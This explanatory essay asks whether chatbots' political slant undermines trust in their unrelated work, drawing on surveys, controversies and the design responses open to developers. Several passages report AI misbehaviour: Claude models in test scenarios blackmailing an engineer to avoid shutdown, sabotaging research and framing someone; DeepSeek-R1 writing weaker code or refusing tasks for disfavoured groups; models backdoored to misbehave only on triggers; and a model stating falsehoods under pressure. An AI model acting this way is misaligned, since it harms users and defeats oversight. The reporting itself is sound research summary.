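Without any such phrase, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reports that the figure for a Western open model was 16%. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds to almost 50%. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal.

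CrowdStrike also asked the model to build a complete web application for a Uyghur community. The application worked, but it never checked who was logging in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws. An equivalent request for a football fan club's website produced less serious flaws.

DeepSeek probably did not train its model to write bad code for particular groups, and CrowdStrike doesn't suggest that it did. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have added training to comply. CrowdStrike suggests that the model may then have come to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which made its work worse on any task where they appeared, as in emergent misalignment. The researchers say they lack the information to confirm this. There are also less sinister possibilities, such as the model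 having seen few good examples of software for unusual clients. CrowdStrike's report doesn't give vulnerability rates for the Western models with the same phrases, which would have helped to rule this out.

The finding also calls for caution because CrowdStrike sells security products and so benefits from concern about unsafe code. Another language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it was right on 91% of the 85 answers that a person also scored. The report doesn't say whether this model could see that the code was for a Uyghur group, which might have affected its verdicts.

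Chance may also explain the headline figure. CrowdStrike tried 121 versions of the instructions, with 250 answers for each, and its figure for Tibet appears to come from one of them. Among that many versions, chance alone would make one or two look that much worse than the plain one. Several phrases about Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong all produced significantly worse code, which is more persuasive, but CrowdStrike didn't publish the rate for each. The refusals are the firmest finding, because a gap between 45% and almost none is too large to be chance and a refusal is easy to recognise.

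Even if every figure is right, the result does not support general distrust of DeepSeek-R1's code. When a request contained nothing sensitive, the model's politics were a poor guide to how well it programmed. But whether a task is neutral can depend on who asks. A bookkeeper in Ohio could have used the model about as safely as the Western one, while a bookkeeper for a Uyghur charity would have had good reason to avoid it.

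A model's slant on one subject is also a poor guide to its slant on others. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with mostly Western models on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China and 100 about American politics. DeepSeek-R1 differed sharply from the other models on the Chinese subjects and hardly at all on the American ones. A copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not stand out on either set, so two products with the same name can differ in slant. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asked four models to write neutral summaries of political news, and DeepSeek's were the most balanced.

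### When training carries over

Whether a slant affects other work depends on how far the effects of the training behind it spread, and developers often find that they spread less than they want. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that efforts to shape the character of Claude, the company's model, have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

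Earlier the same year, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) showed in *Teaching Claude Why* that the result depends on what the training teaches. In fictional workplace scenarios, older Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a rival's research or framed someone for a crime. Training one of these models on about 10,000 similar stories in which the AI behaved well cut the rate of such behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more examples. But the models trained this way did little better on a separate, broader audit of their behaviour.

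Training worked better with another set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave thoughtful advice. These matched the earlier examples on the blackmail tests with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model behaved better in the audit. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about admirable AIs also helped, although neither resembled the tests. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right generalizes better than showing it the action. Their results come from Anthropic's own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones.

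So a company that trains its chatbot to give approved answers to a few political questions has probably changed little else, while one that teaches it a whole outlook may have changed its answers on many subjects. Users can't easily tell which has happened. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues gave two models identical fine-tuning, but the models ended up with different values because they had first trained on different documents about how they should behave. But these studies mainly measured conduct and values, and a model can take on a new outlook without getting worse at arithmetic.

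Narrow effects can be hard to detect. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues, who trained models that misbehaved only when certain words or contexts appeared. Mixing in harmless data, or adding harmless training afterwards, made such models look normal on general tests, but they still misbehaved when a request resembled the original training. If DeepSeek-R1's weaknesses were of this kind, a user could test it on 20 ordinary formulas and never find them. She would have to include details of her real work in the tests, such as the client's name and country.

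### An absorbed lean, deliberate steering and broad damage

A model can come to give the same slanted answer about rent control in three quite different ways, and some are more worrying than others for its work on neutral tasks.

The model may have absorbed its slant from its training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found between 1.7 and 6.3 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones in the training collections of several open models. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the text correlated strongly (0.88) with those the models expressed, though eight issues is a small sample. Companies train on much of the same public text, so an absorbed slant is weak evidence of how careful a company is and should hardly affect the bookkeeper's trust in a formula.

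The company may instead have steered the model on purpose. Graham and colleagues' results suggest that a model's politics can change a lot with little effect on its mathematics. The risk is mainly in tasks that involve whatever the company was steering. She might reasonably check the chatbot's work more closely if the accounts were for a tenants' union, or for a client whom the company or its government disliked.

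Broad damage from faulty training should worry a user most, because it could affect any task. But a political lean is a poor sign of such damage. The damaged models in the experiments recommended crimes and gave dangerous advice, and a user who saw answers like those should also stop relying on the system for bookkeeping. A one-sided answer about rent control is much more likely to come from a model that picked up its lean from its training data or was deliberately given one than from a damaged model.

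## Does the spillover show outside the laboratory?

According to surveys cited in *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), Americans in both parties tend to think popular chatbots lean left. If distrust of a chatbot's politics spreads to its nonpolitical work, Republicans should use these chatbots less than otherwise similar Democrats.

### Use by party

Bloom and Makridis analysed 34,749 Gallup survey responses from American workers in 2024 and 2025. In the last quarter of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats used AI at work at least a few times a week, compared with 22.5% of Republicans. Most office work is politically neutral, so the gap at first looks like spillover.

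However, 57% of the Democrats had a college degree and only 30% of the Republicans did, and graduates tend to have jobs in which AI is more useful. When Bloom and Makridis compared workers with the same education, the gap became small. When they also matched workers by occupation and industry, it sometimes reversed. The comparison isn't perfect, since Gallup's definition of AI included much more than chatbots, and workers often have to use whatever their employer has bought.

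*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used chatbots for any purpose. With a sample this size, the margin of error on the gap is about three percentage points, so the survey rules out widespread avoidance by Republicans, but not the drop of one to three points that the experiments suggest.

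About half of adults said they never used a chatbot. Pew asked them about five possible reasons, and six in ten called lack of interest a major one. Worries about privacy and accuracy came next. Political bias was not on the list, so the survey did not measure how many people avoid chatbots because of it.

Pew Research Center has also asked people about the AI summaries that appear above search results on all kinds of subjects. Among those who had seen them, 54% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats had at least some trust in the information.

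Surveys of particular products would be a better test, because the products differ in slant and reputation, but few pollsters publish those results by party. EMI Research Solutions, a market research firm, found that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT. Use of Google's Gemini was highest among Republicans, at 43%. The firm's respondents were probably keener on AI than most people, since Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found that only 44% of adults ever use ChatGPT. Still, the figures give no sign that Republicans avoid either product.

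A gap between the parties in their use of a smaller product such as Claude would be hard to interpret. If more Democrats than Republicans used it, that might be because more of them know it exists. In March 2026, *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) found that Democrats were 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic, which makes Claude. People with postgraduate degrees were 26 points more likely to have heard of it than people with no education beyond high school. Claude use also varies with age, from 10% of adults under 30 to 1% of those over 64.

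### The politics of the companies

Since 2024, Republicans' opinions of AI companies have improved and Democrats' have worsened, although the political lean of chatbots' answers has mostly stayed the same. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher. The Harris Poll (2026), which ran the survey, describes a steady reversal from when technology companies had better reputations among Democrats.

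The two years are not perfectly comparable because the pollsters changed their scoring in 2026, dropping "values" and "innovation", among other things, and adding "relevance" (Axios, 2026). But Gottfried and colleagues found a similar shift with a different question. They report that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lack confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly. Two years earlier, there was no meaningful gap between the parties.

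If people were reacting to the chatbots' answers, Republicans should have become friendlier only if those answers had moved right. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gave seven chatbots two political quizzes in late 2025. They report in *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* that the mainstream chatbots still leaned left when they answered. Only Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had moved noticeably to the right, and it still came out as an "establishment liberal" on one quiz.

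So the change probably has more to do with the companies' conduct and with who is president. Brookings notes that several technology executives courted Donald Trump after his return to office. Apple's Tim Cook gave him a plaque with a gold base. In Pew's surveys, the share of Democrats without confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans without confidence fell from 70% to 61%. Good Morning America (2026) suggests that this may be because a Republican had replaced a Democrat as president.

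A Democrat who distrusts OpenAI because its leaders seem close to Trump may come to doubt ChatGPT's formulas as a result, and that would still be spillover. Lee and See's account of trust allows for this, because in it people infer a machine's performance from its purpose. Yet Democrats use chatbots as much as Republicans do. Either the new suspicion has not affected their everyday use, or it has only slowed the growth of that use, which one-time surveys can't detect.

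General unease about AI also differs between the parties. *Trust in ChatGPT for political information consumption*, by Chen, Deng and Ahmed (2026), reports that people who saw language models as a greater threat trusted ChatGPT less as a source of political information, and that this link was stronger among liberals than conservatives. Such unease may have nothing to do with slant. Axios cites fears about jobs, energy prices and misuse, and 40% of Democrats expect AI to harm their careers and wages, compared with 32% of Republicans.

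Gender also makes party differences in opinions of AI harder to interpret, because men like AI more than women do and are more often Republican. In one survey by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, 57% of men and 41% of women viewed AI favourably. Opinions of AI also change quickly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier.

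### Comfort with AI in medicine

A diagnosis is right or wrong whatever the patient's politics, so health care is a reasonable place to look for spillover. For *Trends in perception of generative AI in healthcare by US adult demographics* (2026), Rader, Gertz and colleagues surveyed 3,130 American adults in May 2023 and another 3,088 in November 2025. Overall opinion of AI in health care barely changed. Comfort with AI-led primary care, for instance, fell by 1 percentage point. But the parties' views diverged, and Republicans replaced Democrats as the more favourable group.

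| Change from 2023 to 2025, in percentage points | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is better than clinicians at diagnosis | −0.1 | +10.3 |
| AI is better than clinicians at avoiding bias | −10.1 | +7.1 |
| Comfortable with AI-led primary care | −9.0 | +5.3 |
| Comfortable with AI-led therapy | −5.4 | +4.8 |

Democrats seem to have lost faith in AI's fairness more than in its skill. They became less comfortable with AI-led care and less likely to think AI was good at avoiding bias, but no less likely to think it could do better than a clinician at diagnosis. However, belief in AI's diagnostic skill rose by 4 points in the whole population, so Democrats may have missed an increase they would otherwise have shared.

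Age explains little of the partisan split. Comfort with AI-led primary care fell by 8.4 points among adults under 35, who tend to vote Democratic. The overall figure fell by only 1 point, so comfort among older adults must have risen by about 2, and the changes in the two age groups differed by roughly 10 points. Even if the share of young adults were 20 percentage points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, that would account for only about 2 of the 14 points by which the parties diverged. Rader and colleagues also found that adjusting for urban or rural residence made no difference.

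Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. The questions on diagnosis and bias compared AI with clinicians, so a Republican who had come to distrust doctors since the pandemic could rate AI higher by comparison without thinking any better of it. The two surveys also had different participants. Some people who liked AI may have called themselves Democrats in 2023 and Republicans in 2025, which would move both parties' averages even if nobody's opinion of AI changed. Rader and colleagues add that their online sample may not represent the country and that their design can't establish causes.

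They also did not ask whether people thought AI was politically slanted. If people were reacting to left-leaning answers, Republicans should have been put off, which fits badly with the direction of the change.

### Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT

Public controversies offer another way to look for spillover, because each had a date and a clear complaint. In February 2024, users found that Gemini would draw Nazi soldiers and America's founding fathers as people of various races. Conservatives saw the images as proof of a "woke" agenda at Google, which soon stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

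These users had reason to doubt the model's skill as well as its politics, since a picture of the founding fathers that gets their race wrong is a factual error. But the error came from what they objected to. Brookings describes the error as a possible overcorrection for racial bias in training, which would have no obvious effect on the model's ability to write a spreadsheet formula.

Google turned the feature off itself, so a fall in its use would not show what users had chosen. By February 2026, Gemini was the second most used chatbot in the United States, with 24% of adults using it. YouGov (2026) asks people which AI tool they like or prefer using most, and Gemini gained 6.8 points between February and July, more than any other tool. The controversy evidently did no lasting damage to Gemini's overall popularity. But Google builds Gemini into its phones and search engine, so people may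 use it without having decided to trust it, and some conservatives could have left for good without affecting these totals much.

Grok's worst episode came on 8 July 2025, when it praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X, Musk's social network. xAI deleted posts, apologised and blamed a faulty update. Later that month, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it, and the version released the next day named low birth rates instead.

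A bookkeeper who used Grok would have had better reason to worry about her formulas than one who had only received a one-sided answer about rent control, because xAI had released an update without catching a gross failure and might have been careless elsewhere. Pew found that 8% of adults used Grok in February 2026, but without a comparable figure from before the episode, this can't show whether users lost trust in its other abilities.

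The QuitGPT campaign of early 2026 urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Its organisers objected to a large donation that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife made to a pro-Trump group, and to the US immigration enforcement agency's use of OpenAI's technology. The campaign grew at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the defence department just after Anthropic had a dispute with the department. Many people deleted the ChatGPT app that weekend, and Claude became the top free app in Apple's App Store.

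None of these complaints concerned ChatGPT's answers or its competence. The organisers also recommended rival chatbots, so they were not telling people that AI performed poorly.

The longer-run figures are limited evidence that the boycott had a lasting effect. According to YouGov, the share of people who preferred ChatGPT fell by 5.9 points between February and July, but ChatGPT kept a wide lead. Claude, which the protesters had most reason to favour, gained only 0.8 points, perhaps because fewer than half of registered voters had heard of Anthropic. YouGov's published results don't include respondents' reasons or party, and the shift may have other causes, such as Gemini improving or becoming easier to find.

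### The US order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". It covers models bought for any kind of work, with some leeway for national security systems, so an agency that wanted a model only to check invoices would still have to consider its politics.

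In his executive order, Trump effectively made an official argument for spillover, stating that ideological biases built into a model "can distort the quality and accuracy of the output". One of his examples was a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, evidently a reference to Gemini.

The examples support the narrower conclusion that bias can produce false or absurd output on subjects it applies to, such as race and history. An invoice total contains nothing for such a bias to distort. Graham and colleagues' mathematics test also counts against the broader claim.

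Brookings notes that the order classifies concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological, and argues that pressure to make chatbots more conservative in the name of neutrality would itself undermine trust. A Democrat might see a model that complied with the order as biased against her.

In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order, in guidance entitled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts, obtain documents about each model from its supplier, and give users a way to report answers that break the rules. These requirements could help an agency spot slant, but the agency would have to test a slanted model on invoices to find out whether it also makes more mistakes with them.

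### The defence department and Anthropic

In early 2026, the US government stopped using Anthropic's products for ordinary work after a disagreement over values. The defence department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Axios reports that Anthropic refused to lift safeguards against its use for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared it a supply chain risk.

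Trump's instruction covered civilian agencies that had no part in the dispute, and neutral tasks such as writing code and summarising documents. But the stated reason was control over how the military uses AI. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and accused it of trying to dictate how the military fights. He did not claim that Claude performed badly. He gave the defence department and others that depended on Claude up to six months to stop using it, which suggests that they found it useful and hard to replace.

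Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might alter or disable its model during a military operation if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's limits. This concern about Anthropic's integrity could make spillover rational, because a supplier that can change a model can change it for every task. But Anthropic's objections concerned surveillance and weapons, and it had no evident reason to interfere with a civilian agency's payroll.

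The government may also have imposed the ban to pressure the company, in which case it is weak evidence about anyone's trust in Claude. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public stance.

The department's treatment of xAI makes distrust of a model's values look even less important. In July 2025, less than a week after Grok's antisemitic posts, the department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. The two sides had presumably negotiated most of it before the posts, but the department still went ahead. It seems to have cared more about whether a supplier accepted its terms than about what the supplier's chatbot had posted.

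Ordinary Republicans did not turn against Anthropic as the administration did. In the reputation rankings Axios published in May, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th, and Anthropic's scores among Republicans and Democrats differed by only 1 point.

### Usage records that could separate protest from doubt

AI companies have better evidence than the pollsters. Google could have compared how often its existing users asked Gemini for help with code or spreadsheets before and after the images appeared. If they asked fewer political questions but just as many about spreadsheets, they were being cautious only where the slant mattered. If spreadsheet requests also fell, and fell most among users who had received slanted answers, spillover would be a more likely explanation. Google could also check whether the users who stayed began to edit or test Gemini's formulas more often, which would suggest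 they doubted its work. It would have to ask users who closed their accounts why they were leaving.

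## What can developers and deployers do about it?

Suppose Google found that people who had received politically slanted answers from Gemini were asking it for less help with spreadsheets. Google could make those answers less slanted, let users choose a slant, show how well Gemini handles spreadsheets, or keep politics out of the spreadsheet tool. Deployers, organisations such as hospitals that build tools on another company's model, have most of the same options.

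The goal should be calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the AI is, rather than just winning back users, because many people already trust AI too much. Most students in Jones and colleagues' study followed an adviser that was always wrong. A change that raised everyone's trust would help a bookkeeper who ignores an AI's good formulas but harm one who pastes in its bad ones.

### Making political answers less slanted

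Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) tested whether a simple instruction could make models seem less biased. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans. The participants made 180,126 evaluations, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

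Nearly all the models seemed left-leaning. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans saw a slant in the models from all eight companies, and Democrats in those from seven. Some models did much better than others. *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* (Fox Business) gives OpenAI's o3 an average score of −0.17, where negative means a lean towards the Democrats, and says people saw that lean on 27 of the 30 topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and people saw no slant on 21 topics.

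Westwood and colleagues told models to be neutral. Before that instruction, an Alibaba model had argued against the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, whereas a Google model's neutral answer gave strong arguments for both sides. People found the neutral answers better and less slanted, and were more likely to trust them. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models.

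An easy change can recover some trust in political answers. We don't know whether it also makes people rely more on a model's formulas, because nobody in the study used a model for anything but political questions. The participants also didn't know which company's answer they were reading, and a user who has heard that ChatGPT is "woke" may see slant in an answer that she would otherwise call fair. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a warning about ChatGPT's politics made its arguments less persuasive.

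OpenAI and Anthropic now test their own models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, each worded in five ways, from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A version of GPT-5 scores the answers for five faults, such as stating a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones, and estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show any sign of political bias. People who often ask about politics would see more biased answers.

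Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as one about Democratic health policy and one about Republican health policy. It checks whether the model answers both with the same depth and quality. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of the political requests, compared with 5.1%.

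The companies also make promises about their intentions, which matter to users who suspect dishonesty. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) commits the company to keeping ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control". OpenAI has also pledged never to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through system messages, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. Users can't check whether these promises are kept, so outside review would help. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), three outside organisations are working with the company on a review that includes Claude's political conversations.

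### Can everyone agree on what is neutral?

A good score on a company's test doesn't mean users will see a model as neutral. Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test, slightly above Claude. Yet *AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) reports that when Westwood and colleagues repeated their survey in late summer 2025, people rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. Both results can be right, because a model can argue equally well for either side on request and still lean one way when a user asks an open question.

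The instructions in a test also affect how biased a model appears. Schaul (2026) tested models for the *Washington Post* in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* and found clear leanings that can conflict with the companies' promises. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. A reply, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, points out that the *Post* limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. Without the limit, 62% of the OpenAI model's answers gave only left-leaning arguments, and without any of the *Post*'s instructions, 34% did.

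Hall's survey suggests that people agree on neutrality more than one might expect. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in each of the five major models, but Democrats also saw it in three. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant highest for quality. These ratings may exaggerate the appeal of neutrality, since people may be less likely to call an answer slanted if they like it.

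Human graders agreed with one another only 85% of the time in a comparison similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic trains Claude to acknowledge the importance of traditional values alongside progressive views and considers this even-handed, but The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* describes it as bringing Claude into line with American political demands. A Democrat who agrees with that description might trust Claude less because of a change meant to make it fairer.

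AI graders are more consistent than people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed 92% of the time with GPT-5 and 94% of the time with another Claude model. But graders that agree can make the same mistake. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often classed neutral news articles as left-leaning. A company that trusted such a grader might push its model to the right of what readers consider neutral. Hall adds that the public is unlikely to trust companies that grade themselves.

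Neutrality can also make a model less accurate. In 2024, Gemini declined to say whether Hitler had harmed society more than Elon Musk had by posting memes. A chatbot that presented rent control's effect on housing supply as an evenly balanced question would misreport what most academic economists think. A user who noticed would have a fair reason to doubt the chatbot's ability.

Even-handedness also doesn't show that a model is honest about other things. Mythos 5.1 beat its predecessor on Anthropic's political test, but Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to state things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. The bookkeeper would be relying on the wrong evidence if she trusted its invoice summaries more because its politics seemed fair.

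### Letting users choose a slant

A company could instead let each user pick a viewpoint. Hall (2025), in *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, prefers this to quiet personalisation, where a model guesses a user's politics from past conversations and slants its answers to match. He built a prototype that gives a neutral answer first, then lets the user choose answers from openly ideological viewpoints. US procurement guidance leaves room for this because it allows slant that users ask for or can readily see.

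Letting users openly choose the political perspective of an answer removes a good reason for distrust to spread to the AI's unrelated abilities. If the bookkeeper asks for a conservative analysis of rent control and gets one, she learns nothing from it about whether the company is careless or dishonest. She also has little reason to feel that the company is imposing its views on her.

Hall discusses several designs, and each has a drawback. If the chatbot offers other viewpoints after an answer, few people may accept. Showing two opposing answers side by side makes everyone read more, and someone has to decide which two views to include. Asking users to choose a viewpoint in advance is cumbersome because most conversations aren't political.

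The greater danger is that people will trust a like-minded AI more than they should. Messer's participants were more willing to give a like-minded AI access to their phones, and Cheng and colleagues' participants thought an AI more capable when it took their side. Someone who chooses a chatbot's politics might therefore check its formulas less often, even though the formulas are no better.

Hall hopes that a visible choice of slant will keep users alert to bias, but awareness may not be enough. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, correctly recognising a model's bias did not significantly reduce its influence on participants. They hadn't chosen the model's slant, and people who have chosen one may be even less guarded.

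When an AI can adopt a chosen political viewpoint, a sensible precaution would be to apply it only to the political answer, then return to the default, and never let it affect what the AI has permission to do. Nobody seems to have tested this. Companies should also be careful with "like" buttons. Westwood and colleagues told Fox Business that a like doesn't show whether the user was reacting to an answer's slant, and that a model instructed to provide what users like could create an echo chamber.

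If companies instead offered separate chatbots for each political side, even choosing payroll software could become a political statement. Brookings already considers it increasingly likely that chatbots will split along ideological lines.

### Showing how well the AI does the task

Developers and deployers can show users how well the AI has performed on similar tasks. A bookkeeper who wants to know whether an AI's formula works, for example, could check how often its past formulas were correct. When Zhang and Rand showed people how well each party had done at judging headlines, people revised their mistaken beliefs about their opponents' skill. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, students relied less on a bad adviser once they saw its errors. Evidence about performance can therefore correct both too little trust and too much. Neither experiment involved an AI with a political slant,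 so we can only infer that a good record would outweigh dislike of a chatbot's politics.

People may also argue less about accuracy than about fairness. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans about how companies should adjust AI output. People in both countries most strongly supported adjustments for accuracy and safety. They were more cautious about measures to reduce bias, especially in Germany.

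Developers already publish test results by subject. Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers areas including software engineering, health care and professional work. But the bookkeeper can't learn from a standard test score how often the model gets invoice formulas right. Her firm could estimate that by checking a random sample. If 190 of 200 formulas worked, the true rate would probably be within about three percentage points of 95%. If 19 of 20 worked, the margin would be roughly ten points.

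The record should separate wrong answers from refusals, because the difference would matter to a user who can't spot errors. When tested on factual questions without access to references, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Its net accuracy score was about the same.

Developers and deployers should also report accuracy separately from bias. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI in which four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error. Someone who saw only the 90% figure could easily conclude that chatbots get almost everything wrong, so combining bias with error in one measure encourages distrust over bias to spread to unrelated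 abilities.

A developer can also make each answer easier to check. A spreadsheet assistant could apply its formula to three sample invoices and show the totals beside the ones the user entered by hand. This would help both suspicious and overconfident users. It takes some time, and it doesn't work for tasks such as forecasting next year's income.

A good track record won't satisfy someone who thinks the company is dishonest, because a dishonest company could make its AI accurate only where users can check. An audit should therefore include work that users normally can't check, and the company that sells the AI shouldn't choose the sample. The sample should also cover the clients and subjects that users work with, since CrowdStrike's results suggest that a model's code can get worse when a request mentions a sensitive group.

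### Separating politics from other work

A coding assistant doesn't need an opinion on abortion, and if it declines to give one, its users never see a slanted answer from the tool they rely on for work. Bonomi's experiment supports this, because an unwelcome view on abortion weakened the trade advice only when the same speaker gave both. Lopez and colleagues found that when one of four separately voiced home assistants failed, trust in the others stayed almost unchanged.

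Separation also has a drawback, since only the students with a single assistant came to trust it more in the rooms where it worked well. If a company splits its chatbot into separate tools, one tool's failures may not reduce trust in the others, but its successes may not increase that trust either.

A shared brand probably weakens the separation between products, though nobody has tested this with slanted AI. The passengers in Rice and colleagues' study trusted the autopilot less after the oxygen masks failed, even though nothing linked the two except the plane. Users may likewise trust a coding tool less because of a chatbot's slant if both carry the name ChatGPT. Both tools may also run on the same model, and if careless training damaged that model, renaming it wouldn't repair it.

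A deployer could put its own name on the tool, but it should still say whose model the tool uses. If staff found out later, they might reasonably wonder what else the deployer had hidden. An unfamiliar name may also offer limited protection, since Dai and colleagues found that one AI's errors lower people's opinion of others.

Anthropic says that companies building on Claude through its API don't have to follow its even-handedness standards and can configure the model to reflect their own values, within its usage rules. One company could keep its accounting assistant out of politics, and another could build an openly partisan chatbot. A user who objected to the chatbot might then distrust the accounting assistant if she knew that both ran on Claude.

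Refusing to discuss politics is harder in some fields than in others. OpenAI counts declining a political question without a valid reason as a form of bias. A coding tool has a valid reason, but a medical tool often doesn't, because vaccines, abortion and treatment for transgender patients are medical subjects. A medical tool should answer the clinical question and leave out any view on what the law should be.

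| Response | What experiments have tested | What is still inference | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less slanted answers | Instructions to be neutral reduce perceived slant and raise trust in political answers | People will rely more on the AI for neutral tasks | Vague answers where the evidence is clear |
| User-chosen slant | People trust a like-minded AI more and give it more access | Choosing openly reduces distrust without creating too much trust | Unearned trust, echo chambers |
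| Task-level records | Evidence of skill corrects beliefs about people and about a bad AI adviser | A good record outweighs dislike of an AI's politics | Regular audits |
| Separate functions | Disagreement and faults spread less between separate speakers or assistants | Separation works for slanted AI tools that share a brand | Refused questions, less credit carried between tools |

### A hospital whose doctors disagree about politics

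Suppose a hospital with 100 doctors buys an AI tool that warns them about dangerous drug combinations. Its maker also makes a famous chatbot, which half the doctors consider biased against their politics. Each month, the tool gives every doctor ten correct warnings about combinations they would otherwise have prescribed. These figures are invented.

If distrust of the chatbot makes the 50 suspicious doctors accept correct warnings three percentage points less often, 15 more dangerous prescriptions get through each month, or 180 a year. Three points is the top of the most plausible range for the effect of slant.

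The average could be almost identical if 45 of the 50 doctors used the tool exactly as before, while the other five lost so much trust that they rejected 68% of correct warnings instead of 40%, as doctors in *Adjust for Trust* did with correct diagnoses. Then 14 more dangerous prescriptions would get through each month, nearly the same total, but all of them would go to the patients of those five doctors. The hospital would need to compare individual doctors' records to see this.

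Patients lose most. They probably don't know their doctor's politics or that the tool gave a warning, and a patient in a small town may have no other doctor to see. The doctor may never learn that the tool was right. Pharmacists lose too, because they have to catch by hand errors the doctor could have avoided.

Excess trust also causes harm. The tool might give each doctor two wrong warnings a month, each of which, if accepted, would deny a patient a drug she needs. If five doctors trusted the tool too much because they liked the chatbot's politics, and so accepted 26% of wrong warnings instead of 8%, again as in *Adjust for Trust*, they would wrongly withhold about two more drugs a month. That is fewer than the 14 missed warnings only because this tool is usually right. If it gave as many wrong warnings as correct ones, they would wrongly withhold nine more. A campaign urging all staff to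 trust the AI could increase these errors while reducing missed warnings.

The hospital should begin with evidence about the tool, which it can gather and share without asking anyone about politics. Pharmacists could review a random sample of warnings each month without knowing which ones the doctors had accepted, and publish the error rate for each type of drug. Each doctor could then receive a private summary, such as "you rejected 12 warnings last month, and the pharmacists judged 9 of them correct". Doctors who accept too many wrong warnings should get the same kind of summary.

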